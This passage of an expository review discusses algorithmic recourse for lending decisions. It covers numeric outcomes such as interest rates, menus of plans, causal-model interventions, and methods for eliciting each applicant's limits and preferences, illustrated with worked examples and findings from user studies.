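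Researchers in strategic classification, who study how people respond to a model that judges them, have long worked with formulas like this. In one version of the theory, from *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021), each person maximises their total score over several rounds minus a quadratic cost of effort. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people weigh the increase in their probability of acceptance against the cost of achieving that increase. A plausible value function is enough for these researchers because they want to predict how a population will behave, but a lender who advises one applicant needs to know that applicant's own value function.

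A ranking of outcomes is not enough to supply that function. Everybody prefers 9% interest to 18%, yet the four applicants above disagree about what to do. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) illustrates the general point with medical outcomes that run from death to a complete cure. One can put three options in any order by changing the numbers assigned to these outcomes, without changing the order of the outcomes themselves. Interest on a loan is at least measured in dollars, but the effort of getting a raise and the applicant's use for the money are not.

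Ehyaei and colleagues add a term for the value a change has apart from the decision. Savings, for instance, benefit a person whether or not the bank approves the loan. This value can be large. If the applicant's existing debt charges 15%, paying off $8,000 saves her $1,200 a year. She saves more this way in two years than the lower rate on the new loan saves her in three. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that these benefits alone don't justify the effort, since otherwise the person would have a reason to make the change anyway. They also let a person set a minimum net value and accept any plan that exceeds it, which is again a threshold, but one that reflects what the person cares about.

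In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023), each person has an effort budget and gets the best score it allows, whereas the standard problem fixes the outcome and minimises effort. With a budget of one unit, the applicant would get the 18% loan, and with two units the 9% loan. An adviser would need to know only how much effort the applicant can spare, which is easier to ask than what a percentage point is worth to her. But the rule gives no weight to saving effort within the budget, so a borrower who said she could manage ten units might end up using the last five to lower her rate by a tenth of a point.

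### A menu of outcomes

The lender could also let the applicant weigh rate against effort herself. It would find the plan that takes the least effort for each rate, drop any plan that another beats on both rate and effort, and show her the rest. She could then choose between earning $5,000 more for a loan at 18% and repaying $8,000 of debt for a loan at 9%. She can compare these using what she knows about her job, her savings and her reasons for borrowing, without quantifying any of them.

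Some methods already produce similar lists. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) handles numerical outcomes and returns a Pareto front, a list of unbeaten plans like the one MOC returns. Users then choose according to their preferences. But a list is the kind of menu needed here only if its plans lead to different outcomes. *P²CE* (2026) offers Pareto-optimal plans that differ in what they require of the person, while the outcome threshold stays fixed. Such a list could show the applicant several ways to get an 18% loan but leave out the 9% one.

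Computing a menu doesn't have to take much longer than computing a single plan. Spooner and colleagues' search builds an approximation of the model from a sample of its outputs. The sample doesn't depend on the target, so the same one can be used for targets of 12%, 10% and 8%.

Of these approaches, a menu requires the least knowledge of what the person wants, but it still needs a cost function. Somebody has to decide which plan for getting a 9% loan would be easiest for her, and if the function doesn't reflect what she finds difficult, every line of the menu may contain the wrong plan.

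Lenders may have their own reasons to dislike menus. Barocas and colleagues warn that offering many explanations, or letting people explore the model freely, can reveal enough for an outsider to reconstruct it. Ehyaei and colleagues explain that if a plan is the smallest change that succeeds, every smaller change must fail, so each answer reveals the model's decisions across a whole region. A menu of ten rates reveals ten such regions for every customer. A menu of two lines reveals much less, and a lender with only a few prices has less to hide.

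### Bands and unordered classes

Another way to avoid choosing an exact number is to sort the numbers into bands and treat each band as a class, much as the *RecourseBench* comparison did when it split house prices into two groups. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) calls this naive because it does not guide the search within a band.

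Grouping interest rates into bands can hide large differences. Suppose the bands are under 10%, 10% to 15%, and over 15%. A borrower whose rate falls from 14.9% to 10.1% stays in the same band, so the change doesn't count as an improvement, although it saves her about $830 on a three-year loan of $10,000. A fall from 10.1% to 9.9% counts as a success but saves about $34. A search for the change that takes the least effort will also tend to stop as soon as it reaches the better band, even if a little more effort would bring a much lower rate. These problems don't arise when the lender charges only one rate per band. The applicant's lender has only two rates, so two bands lose no information.

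Zhao and colleagues use exact values instead of bands. They train a neural network to separate what determines the output from a person's other characteristics. The method then holds those other characteristics fixed and moves the output towards the target in small steps, generating a matching case at each step. These intermediate cases could be used to build a menu, although the procedure doesn't ensure that each one is the easiest way to reach its output. The method also needs a "predefined output" to move towards, so the user has to choose an exact number, which the bands were meant to avoid.

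When the outcomes are classes with no natural order, people may not agree on which outcome is favourable. Suppose a company's model assigns new recruits to sales, support or engineering. One recruit in support wants engineering and another wants sales. When there are more than two classes, *NICE* (2021) lets the user ask for either a specific class or any class other than the current one. With the second option, the recruit who wants engineering could receive instructions for getting into sales, if sales is closer.

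Asking people which class they want is fairly easy, and much easier than asking them to pick a point on a scale, but their first choice may not be enough. If engineering would take two years of study and sales only a short course, the recruit might settle for sales. The method can't account for this unless she has also said how much less she would like sales.

### When the advice is to ask for a different loan

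Loan amounts have a clear order. For this case, Ehyaei and colleagues propose a separate classifier for each amount, with the condition that anyone the lender would approve for a large loan, it would also approve for a smaller one. Finding the change that takes the least effort and gets approval for a given amount is then the standard yes/no problem, and the effort required never falls as the amount increases. Solving the problem for every amount would produce a menu of amounts.

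Ehyaei and colleagues use the family to plan for all applicants together, so that the advice doesn't send everyone to the same spot just past the boundary. The amount can change along with the person's features, but the cost function counts only changes to the features. They therefore add a constraint that the amount may not fall. Without it, an individual's lowest-cost plan would be to ask for less, which always makes approval easier. They tested their general approach on artificial data with yes/no classifiers, so this extension remains theoretical.

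Most recourse methods have no such constraint, and examples in the literature often change the loan itself. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, an applicant gets approved by raising her income by 10% and asking to borrow 3% less. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a homeowner gets approved by extending a mortgage from 10 years to 20. All 82 successful plans in Dandl and colleagues' credit example shortened the loan. Changing the amount or length gives applicants a different loan without raising their income or reducing their existing debt.

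Asking for a slightly smaller loan may be excellent advice, since asking for 3% less takes a moment, whereas getting a raise may take a year. The standard problem counts the smaller loan as effort, although what the applicant gives up is part of the outcome. This wouldn't matter if her loss were measured correctly, because subtracting it from the outcome's value or adding it to the effort gives the same total. But the effort is usually estimated from how widely loan amounts vary among other applicants, which doesn't account for why she needs the money. If a new roof costs $10,000, a loan of $9,700 may be enough with $300 from her savings, while a loan of $6,000 may be useless.

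Extending the term in the mortgage example gets the homeowner approved, but he pays more interest overall. On $100,000 at 6%, going from 10 years to 20 cuts the monthly payment from $1,110 to $716 and raises the total interest from about $33,000 to about $72,000. The method records only the change in one feature, the loan's term.

A lender decides on the amount, the rate and the term together. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) addresses a similar problem in machines that control several quantities at once, and concludes that what counts as a "different enough" output depends on the context. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) offers a more explicit solution for decisions that come from an optimisation program, such as a plan with many parts. The affected person describes a "favored solution space",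 a set of decisions they would welcome, and the method looks for the smallest change that leads the program to a decision in that set. In the strict version, every optimal decision must lie in the set, so the person gets a welcome decision even if several are tied for optimal.

A borrower could describe such a set with a limit on each term, say at least $10,000 at no more than 10%. But separate limits can't express a trade-off. An offer of $9,900 at 7% would fail, although she would probably prefer it to $10,000 at 10%. Combining the terms into a single number can also rank offers badly. If she judges loans by the monthly payment, $10,000 at 18% over five years looks better than $10,000 at 9% over three, because she would pay $254 a month instead of $318, but she would pay $5,236 in interest instead of $1,448.

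## The case for recommending actions rather than feature changes

A counterfactual explanation describes the feature values a borrower needs to reach the outcome she wants, but not the actions that would produce them. A raise, longer hours and a new employer can all increase her income by the same amount, but they differ in how long they take and in what else they change.

### One action, several features

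Barocas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lender that considers income and length of employment. To put numbers on their example, suppose the lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and five points for each year in the current job, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant earns $40,000 and has been in her job for two years.

| Situation | Income | Years in job | Points | Decision |
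|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $40,000 | 2 | 50 | Refused |
| Counterfactual: $10,000 more income | $50,000 | 2 | 60 | Approved |
| She finds a job that pays $50,000 | $50,000 | 0 | 50 | Refused |
| She waits a year and gets a $5,000 raise | $45,000 | 3 | 60 | Approved |

The counterfactual is true, but taking a new job would not get her approved. She would reach the recommended income but lose the ten points she had earned for two years of service, leaving her score unchanged. Waiting would get her approved with half the increase in income. A standard search could find the features in the last row, but it would penalize them as two separate changes, even though waiting alone produces both.

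If a lender tells a loan applicant to earn more but doesn't mention length of employment, she has no reason to avoid changing jobs. She may not even know that the lender considers length of employment, or that a new job could therefore hurt her application.

The lender can be misled too, because people can often change a feature without doing what the lender intended. An applicant advised to build up savings could borrow the money from a relative just before reapplying. Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model what happens when many people respond to advice in this way. The lender's predictions get worse, it retrains the model, and the advice stops working. In their tests on credit data, models that accounted for the causal effects of people's responses gave people less incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment.

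### Time and the rest of life

Suppose an applicant could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in her job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait, since she would qualify at the same time. But if she needs the money now and can increase her income right away, the advice to wait is useless. Barocas and colleagues use this case to show that the right feature to recommend depends on how long each action takes and when she needs the loan, which a distance between two sets of features doesn't measure.

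Some actions take so long that the lender may have retrained its model before the person finishes. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, give the example of earning a master's degree. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* proposes counting time as part of an action's cost, using a diagram of which features affect which. It also argues that advice can deepen inequality for disadvantaged groups if it ignores time.

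Side effects on the rest of a person's life also depend on which action she takes. Working longer hours might take away her evenings with her children, while a new job that raised her income by the same amount might not, but a method that uses only her income has to treat the two as equal. To account for the difference, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues regard collecting all that as a serious invasion of privacy.

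### Recourse as the cheapest intervention

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build the consequences of an action into the search. They start from a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each feature from its causes and from a term for everything unobserved about the person. In their example, people save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + u

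An action is an intervention on this model. It sets one feature to a new value and lets the other equations run as before. The recourse problem becomes

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) = 1

where A is a set of interventions and x_A is the person's features once all the consequences have worked through. The cost covers only what the person changes deliberately.

The lender in the example approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so her total is $200,000, which is $25,000 short. If the features were independent, she would need either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings.

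With the causal model, each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the total directly and another $1.50 through savings (5 × $0.30). A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough. To confirm this, the method goes through three steps:

1. Work out the unobserved term from her current situation: u = $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate her savings: 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

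The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000. The standard method would have recommended saving another $5,000, but the raise takes about half as much effort by Karimi and colleagues' measure. They also prove that, if the causal model is correct, the least demanding intervention never takes more effort than acting directly on the counterfactual.

Ignoring causes made the recommended change larger than this applicant needed, but it can also make a recommended change too small. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) imagine a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least one unit. If an applicant's margin is half a unit and her spending rises by a share α of any extra income, she needs to earn 0.5/(1 − α) more, rather than the half unit she would need if her spending stayed the same. That is a full unit if she spends half of the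 extra income, and no raise is enough if she spends all of it.

The savings example also leaves out time. If people save 30% of each year's salary, a $10,000 raise takes a year to add $3,000 to the applicant's savings. On the day the raise starts, her total is $210,000, and the lender would still refuse her.

Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the standard method recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the loan by two months, and they estimated that this would take 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the standard recommendations required on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. These estimates depend on causal equations that Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data themselves,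 and the man would also get 41% less money than he asked for.

A causal model does allow more sensible hard limits. For instance, people can't change their credit score directly, but changes they make to their salary or savings can affect it. The same search can include each person's own limits, as in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*. But it can't handle the job change, because the method assumes that each action sets a single feature. Karimi and colleagues left actions that set several features at once for later work.

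### When the causal model is wrong

Karimi and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that we rarely know the true causal model. If the applicant saves only 20% of the recommended $10,000 raise, her total comes to $220,000 and the lender refuses her again.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without the true equations, however much data they have. An example adapted from Plečko and colleagues shows why. Suppose a training course adds one point to people's scores on average, and the pass mark is 1. Without the course, the average score is 0 and one applicant scores 0.5. The course might preserve everyone's distance from the average, raising her score to 1.5, or reverse that distance, leaving her at 0.5. If the distances are symmetrical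 around the average, both possibilities produce the same distribution of scores, with and without the course, so even a randomised experiment couldn't distinguish between them.

A course that reverses everyone's ranking is far-fetched, so this shows only that causal advice isn't guaranteed to work, not that it usually fails. Karimi and colleagues also give a good reply to the general objection in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Leaving out the causal model doesn't avoid causal assumptions, because the standard method assumes that no feature affects any other, or that people can hold everything else constant at no cost. For salary and savings, an estimate of 30% when the true figure is 20% is still closer to the truth than zero.

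A more practical reply is to allow for the uncertainty. The 2020 work on imperfect knowledge uses Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that averages over many possible equations instead of choosing one. It accepts an action only if the expected score clears the threshold by a safety margin:

E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ · SD[h]

SD[h] is the standard deviation of the predicted score across the possible equations, and a larger γ makes the advice more cautious. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on simulated loan applicants, so they knew the true equations and could check whether each recommendation would work. The table gives the share that worked. Cost is the size of the change relative to each feature's range.

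| Causal equations | Linear classifier: success | Linear classifier: cost | Neural network: success | Random forest: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted, linear | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 94% |
| Fitted, flexible curves | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 92% |
| Gaussian process with margin | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 100% |

The plans that failed with the linear classifier may not have been far off. On average, plans from the linear equations required only slightly less effort than the ones that worked. The plan that takes the least effort always stops right at the decision boundary, so even slightly overestimating an action's effect can turn an approval into a refusal. The safety margin fixed this, but its plans required about 14% more effort than those from the true equations.

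This test assumed that we know which features affect which. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*. In their mortgage example, the data fit equally well whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest plan for each case fails in the other, while a slightly harder plan that changes both savings and debt works in both.

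As the number of possible causal diagrams grows, it gets harder to find a plan that works under all of them. In simulations with 20 linked features and 20 possible diagrams, Li and colleagues found such a plan for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those plans would have worked in reality. When they required success under only 80% of the diagrams, they found plans for 436 people, but only 184 would have worked, even though all 436 plans had passed a fresh check against the fitted models. The relaxed rule lets a plan fail under four diagrams, and the true diagram may be one of them.

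### Learning from what people have done

Another approach starts with a list of real actions. *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces* (Naggita, Walter and Blum, 2024) contrasts feature-based dietary advice, such as cutting calcium from 309 to 113 mg and raising fibre from 4.1 to 50.1 g, with advice to eat particular foods. Each food changes many nutrients at once, and the person doesn't need to know by how much.

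If the effects and costs of the actions are known, a solver can pick the lowest-cost set whose combined effects are enough to get the desired prediction. The calculation resembles GAM Coach's, except that one option can change many features. For example, the job change from the first table would be a single action that adds $10,000 to income and subtracts two years from length of employment.

Someone still has to specify how each action changes a person's features. Naggita and colleagues therefore also train neural networks on pairs of people and the best actions for them, then use the networks to advise new people. This doesn't require access to the decision model or knowledge of what each action does to the features. The paper suggests healthcare records and school counsellors' past successful college recommendations as sources of training data. But a successful action in these records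 may not have been the best one, because something easier might also have worked. The paper reports accurate results on artificial datasets and on datasets built from public health data, which is weaker evidence than a trial with people who followed the advice.

Plečko and colleagues want records of the same person before and after acting. In their example, a student scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1, then attends office hours, which add one point. If nothing else changed, she would score exactly 1 and pass. Her ability stays the same, but her sleep and stress vary, and in their model her chance of passing is only one half. Paired records can show how much of a person's result carries over to the next attempt, which data on single attempts can't. A lender could collect these records by following the people it advises, though it would have to correct for the fact that only refused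 applicants act on the advice.

### When actions change a price

Karimi and colleagues work with yes/no decisions but note that most of their probabilistic approach extends to numerical ones. However, an error has different consequences when the decision is numerical.

Suppose the lender in the savings example also sets an interest rate. The rate is 12% for a total of $225,000 and falls by 0.1 percentage points for every further $1,000. The applicant wants a rate of at most 10%, which requires a total of $245,000. The table shows what a $20,000 raise would bring her, depending on how much of it she saves, and how large a raise she would need to get 10%.

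| Share of raise saved | Total after a $20,000 raise | Decision | Rate | Raise needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $250,000 | Approved | 9.5% | $18,000 |
| 20% | $240,000 | Approved | 10.5% | $22,500 |
| 10% | $230,000 | Approved | 11.5% | $30,000 |
| 0% | $220,000 | Refused | None | $45,000 |

An adviser who assumes that the applicant saves 30% would predict approval, and would be right even if the applicant saved only 10%. A test that counted approvals would record a success. But she would be offered a rate of 11.5% instead of the 9.5% she expected, and she would turn the loan down. The error also grows with the size of the raise. If she saves 10% instead of 30%, the rate is 2 points higher than predicted after a $20,000 raise and 4 points higher after a $40,000 raise.

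On the other hand, small errors matter less when a lender adjusts the interest rate rather than refusing the loan. The original plan, a $10,000 raise, brings her to exactly $225,000. If she saved 29% of it instead of 30%, she would fall $500 short and get no loan. If the lender extended the same price scale below $225,000, that shortfall would add 0.05 points to her rate.

The safety margin is easy to adapt by requiring the expected rate plus γ standard deviations to be at most 10%. But caution can require a larger raise. She would need $30,000 instead of $18,000 to be sure of a 10% rate whether she saves 10%, 20% or 30% of the raise. Adding $9,000 directly to her savings would also bring her total to $245,000, regardless of how much of a raise she would save. If the adviser is unsure about her saving habits, that is a reason to recommend adding to her savings directly, even if the raise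 looks easier.

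## The case for asking each person about limits and preferences

If an adviser doesn't know how much of a raise an applicant would save, the adviser could ask her. Some researchers think recourse should start from such questions, because no developer can know what a particular person is able to change. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, imagine a bank that advises a refused applicant to cut her monthly spending. Most customers with her profile could do that, but she has high medical bills after a recent illness. Her profile doesn't mention the illness, so neither more data about other customers nor a better causal model would reveal the mistake.

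She could tell the bank about two kinds of constraints. *Hard constraints* are limits on which features she can change, and *soft constraints* describe how difficult each possible change is for her. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* defines both terms and gives the example of someone who can easily raise her income, but by 10% at most, and who could increase her savings by 50% with great difficulty. The search excludes plans that violate her hard constraints and uses her soft constraints to rank the rest.

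### Stating limits and difficulties

GAM Coach collects both kinds of constraint on a web page. It first shows five plans based on default costs. The user can then set an acceptable range for any feature, limit how many features a plan may change, and rate how hard each feature is to change. Each rating multiplies the cost of changing that feature by 0.1 for "very easy", 0.5 for "easy", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard". "Impossible" removes the feature from the search. The user then requests five new plans, and repeats the process until a plan suits her.

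A single rating can change which plan is easiest. The borrower with the model's 13% interest rate could most easily get 10% by cutting her debt, which has a difficulty score of 2. If she rates that change as "hard", its score doubles to 4, and the easiest plan becomes a shorter term combined with a higher income, with a score of 2.5.

Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023), in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, ask people how they would like to divide their effort. With their method, UP-AR, an applicant might put 80% of her effort into shortening the loan and 20% into borrowing less. She can also set ranges for features, and rank changes that have no halfway point, such as finding a guarantor. The search moves in small steps and picks the features for each step at random, favouring those that have a high share and are easy to change. If finding a guarantor then secures approval, the method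 undoes earlier steps that she no longer needs.

Yetukuri and colleagues illustrate this with three applicants who have identical features. Each wants $8,072 over 30 months and has no guarantor. The method of Ustun and colleagues gives all three the same plan, while UP-AR gives each a different one:

| Applicant | Effort on term and amount | Would find a guarantor | New term | New amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
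| Any of them, without preferences | Not asked | Not asked | 25 months | $5,669 |
| Alice | 80% and 20% | Yes | 20 months | $7,372 |
| Bob | 80% and 20% | No | 10 months | $6,472 |
| Chris | 20% and 80% | Yes | 27 months | $5,272 |

Bob gets the plan he asked for, but he may not like it. He would have to repay about $647 a month before interest, compared with Alice's $369. He told the system which changes he preferred, but he had no way to tell it whether he could afford the resulting loan.

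### What people do with these controls

Wang and colleagues tested GAM Coach with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They kept the 41 who correctly answered at least four of eight questions about the tool. Each participant pretended to be a rejected loan applicant from a set of 500 real cases on a lending website, and used the tool until they found at least one satisfactory plan. The researchers logged what participants did and asked them to explain their choices.

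Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans that reflected preferences they had entered, and 8 chose from the default plans. Participants typically went through three rounds, or about 15 plans, and took just under nine minutes on average to find a satisfactory one. They disagreed most visibly about the loan amount. Participants rated changing it "very easy" for six of the 63 plans they chose and "impossible" for nine, so no single default could have suited everyone.

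The preference for personalised plans is less clear than the count of 33 to 8 suggests. Someone who goes through three rounds sees five default plans and ten later ones, so picking at random would favour the later plans two to one. There was also no control group that could request more plans without entering preferences. And the participants were only pretending, so they could say they would reduce their credit card balance without having to do it.

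Judging by the logs, people also don't seem to arrive with settled preferences. Of those who rated a difficulty, 28% immediately changed the rating, usually to a more extreme one. Of those who set a range, 88% immediately changed it, though some of these changes may just be slider adjustments. Most participants (32) also tried out hypothetical feature values, which the task didn't require. They later set a preference for about half the features they had tried out, compared with 14% of the others. Seven participants reported plans that made no sense to them, such as one that secured approval by borrowing $13 more. That oddity comes from the model, and stating preferences wouldn't fix it.

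Koh, Kim and Jo (2024) directly compared the usefulness of limits and difficulty ratings in *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization*. Their 30 participants, mostly men in their twenties, played the role of refused applicants while using four versions of a tool. One version let them set limits on features, another let them set priorities by giving each feature a weight, a third offered both, and the fourth offered neither. Everyone used each version twice, with up to five rounds each time.

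Either kind of control produced plans that people rated as more satisfactory and easier to act on than those from the version without controls. Limits reduced frustration, whereas priorities increased mental demand and effort. But people rated the plans they got from limits about as highly as the plans they got from priorities, and they succeeded about as often:

| Controls | Attempts that found a useful plan | Average rounds |
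|---|---|---|
| Limits only | 55 of 60 | 2.25 |
| Priorities only | 54 of 60 | 2.28 |
| Both | 57 of 60 | 2.12 |

So limits were better to use but didn't produce measurably better plans. The interviews help explain why. A limit restricts plans exactly as stated, but 23 of the 30 participants wondered what effect their weights had. One had given a feature a weight of 10 and still received plans that changed it. People used weights much less once limits became available, while adding weights hardly affected their use of limits. Some still liked weights because they could set a rough priority without knowing how much they could change, which they would need to know to set a limit.

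Yetukuri and colleagues also asked 40 students and employees what they would want from a bank that had refused them a loan. 60% wanted to influence the suggestions with preference scores, and 30% wanted several plans to choose from. This was a single question with four possible answers, and nobody had tried any of the options, so the results are weak evidence about which would work best.

### Learning from choices

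De Toni and colleagues doubt that people can put numbers on their own preferences. Their system, PEAR, asks people to choose between complete plans and infers the costs from their choices. It assumes that each person has a hidden set of weights, one for each feature, that determine how hard each change is. If information is available about how changes affect one another, the cost of a change can also depend on the person's other features, so a raise might be easier to get after a degree than before. PEAR works in a loop:

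1. It starts with a probability distribution over the weights, based on what is known about people in general.
2. It generates plans that would succeed and selects a few of them, typically two to four. The selection aims to make the plan she likes best as easy for her as possible, given the uncertainty about her weights. This favours plans that suit different kinds of people, so her choice is informative.
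3. She picks the plan she prefers.
4. It updates the distribution, giving more probability to weights that would explain her choice.
5. It moves her profile forward, hypothetically, by the first step of the chosen plan, and returns to step 2. If the new profile would already be successful, it starts again from her real one.

After a fixed number of rounds, PEAR searches for the plan with the lowest cost under the average of the remaining weights.

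The update allows for mistakes. In the more realistic version, the probability that she picks plan I from a set is proportional to

exp(−λ · cost(I))

where a larger λ means that she chooses the easier plan more reliably. Suppose she must either get a raise or repay a debt. Repaying the debt costs 2. The raise costs 1 if she is the kind of person who finds raises easy and 3 if she isn't, and both are equally likely. On average, the raise also costs 2, so there is nothing to choose between the plans. With λ = 1, she picks the debt plan with probability 0.73 if she finds raises hard and 0.27 if she finds them easy. If she picks it, the probability that she finds raises hard therefore goes up from 50% to 73%, and the expected cost of the raise goes up to about 2.5. A second choice of the same kind would bring the probability to 88%.

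De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated people with randomly drawn weights. They measured how much harder the recommended plan was than the ideal one, with 1 being the excess difficulty when using average preferences. After ten questions, the excess fell to between 0.09 and 0.45. It was lowest when people chose among four plans without making mistakes, and highest when they chose between two and sometimes made mistakes. On credit data, PEAR's plans had an average difficulty of 100, compared with 162 for the impersonal method it builds on. Another impersonal method matched PEAR on difficulty but found plans for only 57% of people, compared with 89% for PEAR.

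These simulated people chose according to the same kind of formula that PEAR was fitting, which is the most favourable case for the method. A real applicant might reject a plan for a reason that no feature weight can represent, such as the health insurance that comes with a job. De Toni and colleagues agree that the method needs testing on real users, and note that it is hard to create a realistic situation in which people feel a machine has treated them unfairly.

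### Covering many possible preferences at once

It is also possible to prepare for many kinds of people without asking any questions in advance. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, generate a large number of plausible cost functions at random. Each one has its own set of changeable features, its own preferences among them and its own way of measuring a change. They then look for a small set of plans S that minimises

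(1/M) · Σᵢ min cost(x, x′; Cᵢ)

where C₁ to C_M are the random cost functions and the minimum is over the plans x′ in S. The minimum is there because a person who receives several plans needs only one that suits her.

This can lead to different advice from minimising the average cost. Suppose three plans would all succeed, and half of all applicants find raises easy while the other half find repaying debt easy:

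| Plan | Cost if raises are easy | Cost if repaying debt is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Repay debt | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Some of each | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the lender can show only one plan, it should show the compromise. If it can show two, it should show the other two plans instead, because every applicant then has an option that costs 1.

In tests, the method satisfied up to 26 percentage points more simulated users than the best alternatives. A user counted as satisfied if the cost was below a set threshold. Human judges preferred the method's plans 57% of the time and those of Ustun and colleagues' method 25% of the time. Yadav and colleagues also let people name the features they are willing to change or provide a complete cost function, though they doubt that many people could provide one.

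This approach suits people who can't describe their preferences but can recognize a good plan. It works less well for someone with unusual constraints, like the applicant with medical bills, because a small set of plans has to cover the more common cases first.

### When a limit leaves no plan

A person who states her limits gets advice that respects them, if such advice exists. Every hard constraint removes plans from the search and may leave none. The applicant in the first example needed either $5,000 more income or $8,000 less debt, so no method can help her if she can change neither.

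*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* measures how often this happens. The researchers propose three ways to collect preferences before generating any plan:

- People sort features into those they can change and those they can't.
- They also rank the changeable ones by difficulty.
- They give each feature a difficulty score, with a separate mark for "impossible".

A ranking or score then has to become a weight in the cost function. If r is a feature's position on a scale from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, its weight is

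w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · r^α

The person's answer determines r, but the researchers choose α. With weights from 1 to 7 and four ranked features, α = 1 gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, while α = 2 gives 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7. Both sets of weights preserve the person's ranking, but they can lead to different plans.

The researchers built iCARMA to produce plans quickly. It consists of two neural networks trained together, one that selects which features to change and one that sets the size of each change. A third model estimates the causal consequences. A hard constraint on a feature prevents the first network from selecting it, but the feature can still change as a result of something else.

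The researchers compared iCARMA with an exhaustive search that was given the true causal equations. Their main dataset consists of artificial loan applicants modelled on German credit records. Income, savings, loan amount and loan duration are changeable in principle, but the researchers let each applicant change only a random selection of these four features. In the table, a plan is plausible if the person's new profile is at least as common in the data as the old one. The exhaustive search had to meet this condition, while iCARMA was only penalised for breaking it.

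| Features a person can change | Exhaustive search: validity | Exhaustive search: cost | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausibility | iCARMA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 89% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 69% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 54% | 0.078 | 99% | 48% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.077 | 84% | 26% | 0.076 |

With only one changeable feature, the exhaustive search found a valid plan for just 22% of people. Most of this drop comes from the plausibility condition. When the researchers removed it, the search found plans for 88%, so only about 12% of people had no successful change at all within the range searched. The condition is demanding, since a person with a very typical profile can fail it by becoming slightly unusual. But it also rules out unrealistic plans. Someone who can change only her savings, for example, may need an amount that few people with her income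 have ever saved. The true share of people without a realistic plan probably lies somewhere between 12% and 78%.

The recourse costs are averaged only over the plans that succeeded. As limits tighten, the people who would have needed the largest changes may drop out of the average, so the fact that costs hardly change from row to row doesn't show that the limits are harmless.

On data from real borrowers, iCARMA's validity fell from 88% to 75% when the researchers assigned the borrowers random limits. They didn't ask the borrowers what they could change, so the number of features a typical applicant would rule out is unknown.

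Soft constraints don't remove any plans, so the exhaustive search still succeeded for 96% of people when people only ranked the four features. But 44% still received a plan that changed the feature they found hardest, compared with 61% without rankings. With iCARMA, rankings reduced this share from 85% to 3%, but the plausibility of its plans fell from 89% to 53%, almost as low as when people could change only two features. If some people rank a change last because it is impossible for them, a system that collects only rankings will count useless plans as successes.

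The same work includes a case study on fairness. The researchers assigned each artificial applicant a race at random, so race was unrelated to anything else in the data. They let everyone change two features. In one scenario, 90% of white applicants but only 5% of non-white applicants received a "privileged" profile, which made them more likely to be able to change income and savings. Applicants without this profile could mostly change the loan's amount and duration. This produced racial gaps in the cost and plausibility of plans, which an audit would have missed if it assumed everyone could change all four features. Women already faced higher-cost plans than men in this dataset, and non-white women did worst. Because the researchers built the unequal limits into the scenario, the study shows how a disparity could stay hidden but doesn't tell us whether real lenders have one.

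When the outcome is a number, a person who can't reach one target may still be able to reach a less ambitious one. Suppose the borrower with the 13% quote can't reduce her debt. She can still reach 11% by shortening her term. The cost of reaching 10% rises from 2 to 2.5, and 8.5% is out of reach because her other two changes together lower the rate only to 9.5%. A system with a fixed target of 8.5% would tell her that she has no recourse, while one that could vary the target would offer her 9.5%.

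### Whether people would answer truthfully

iCARMA assumes that people report their limits truthfully, because lying would only get them worse advice. This is convincing as long as the answers affect only the advice. If an applicant falsely claims that she can't repay debt, the lender tells her to get a raise instead, and its approval rule stays the same.

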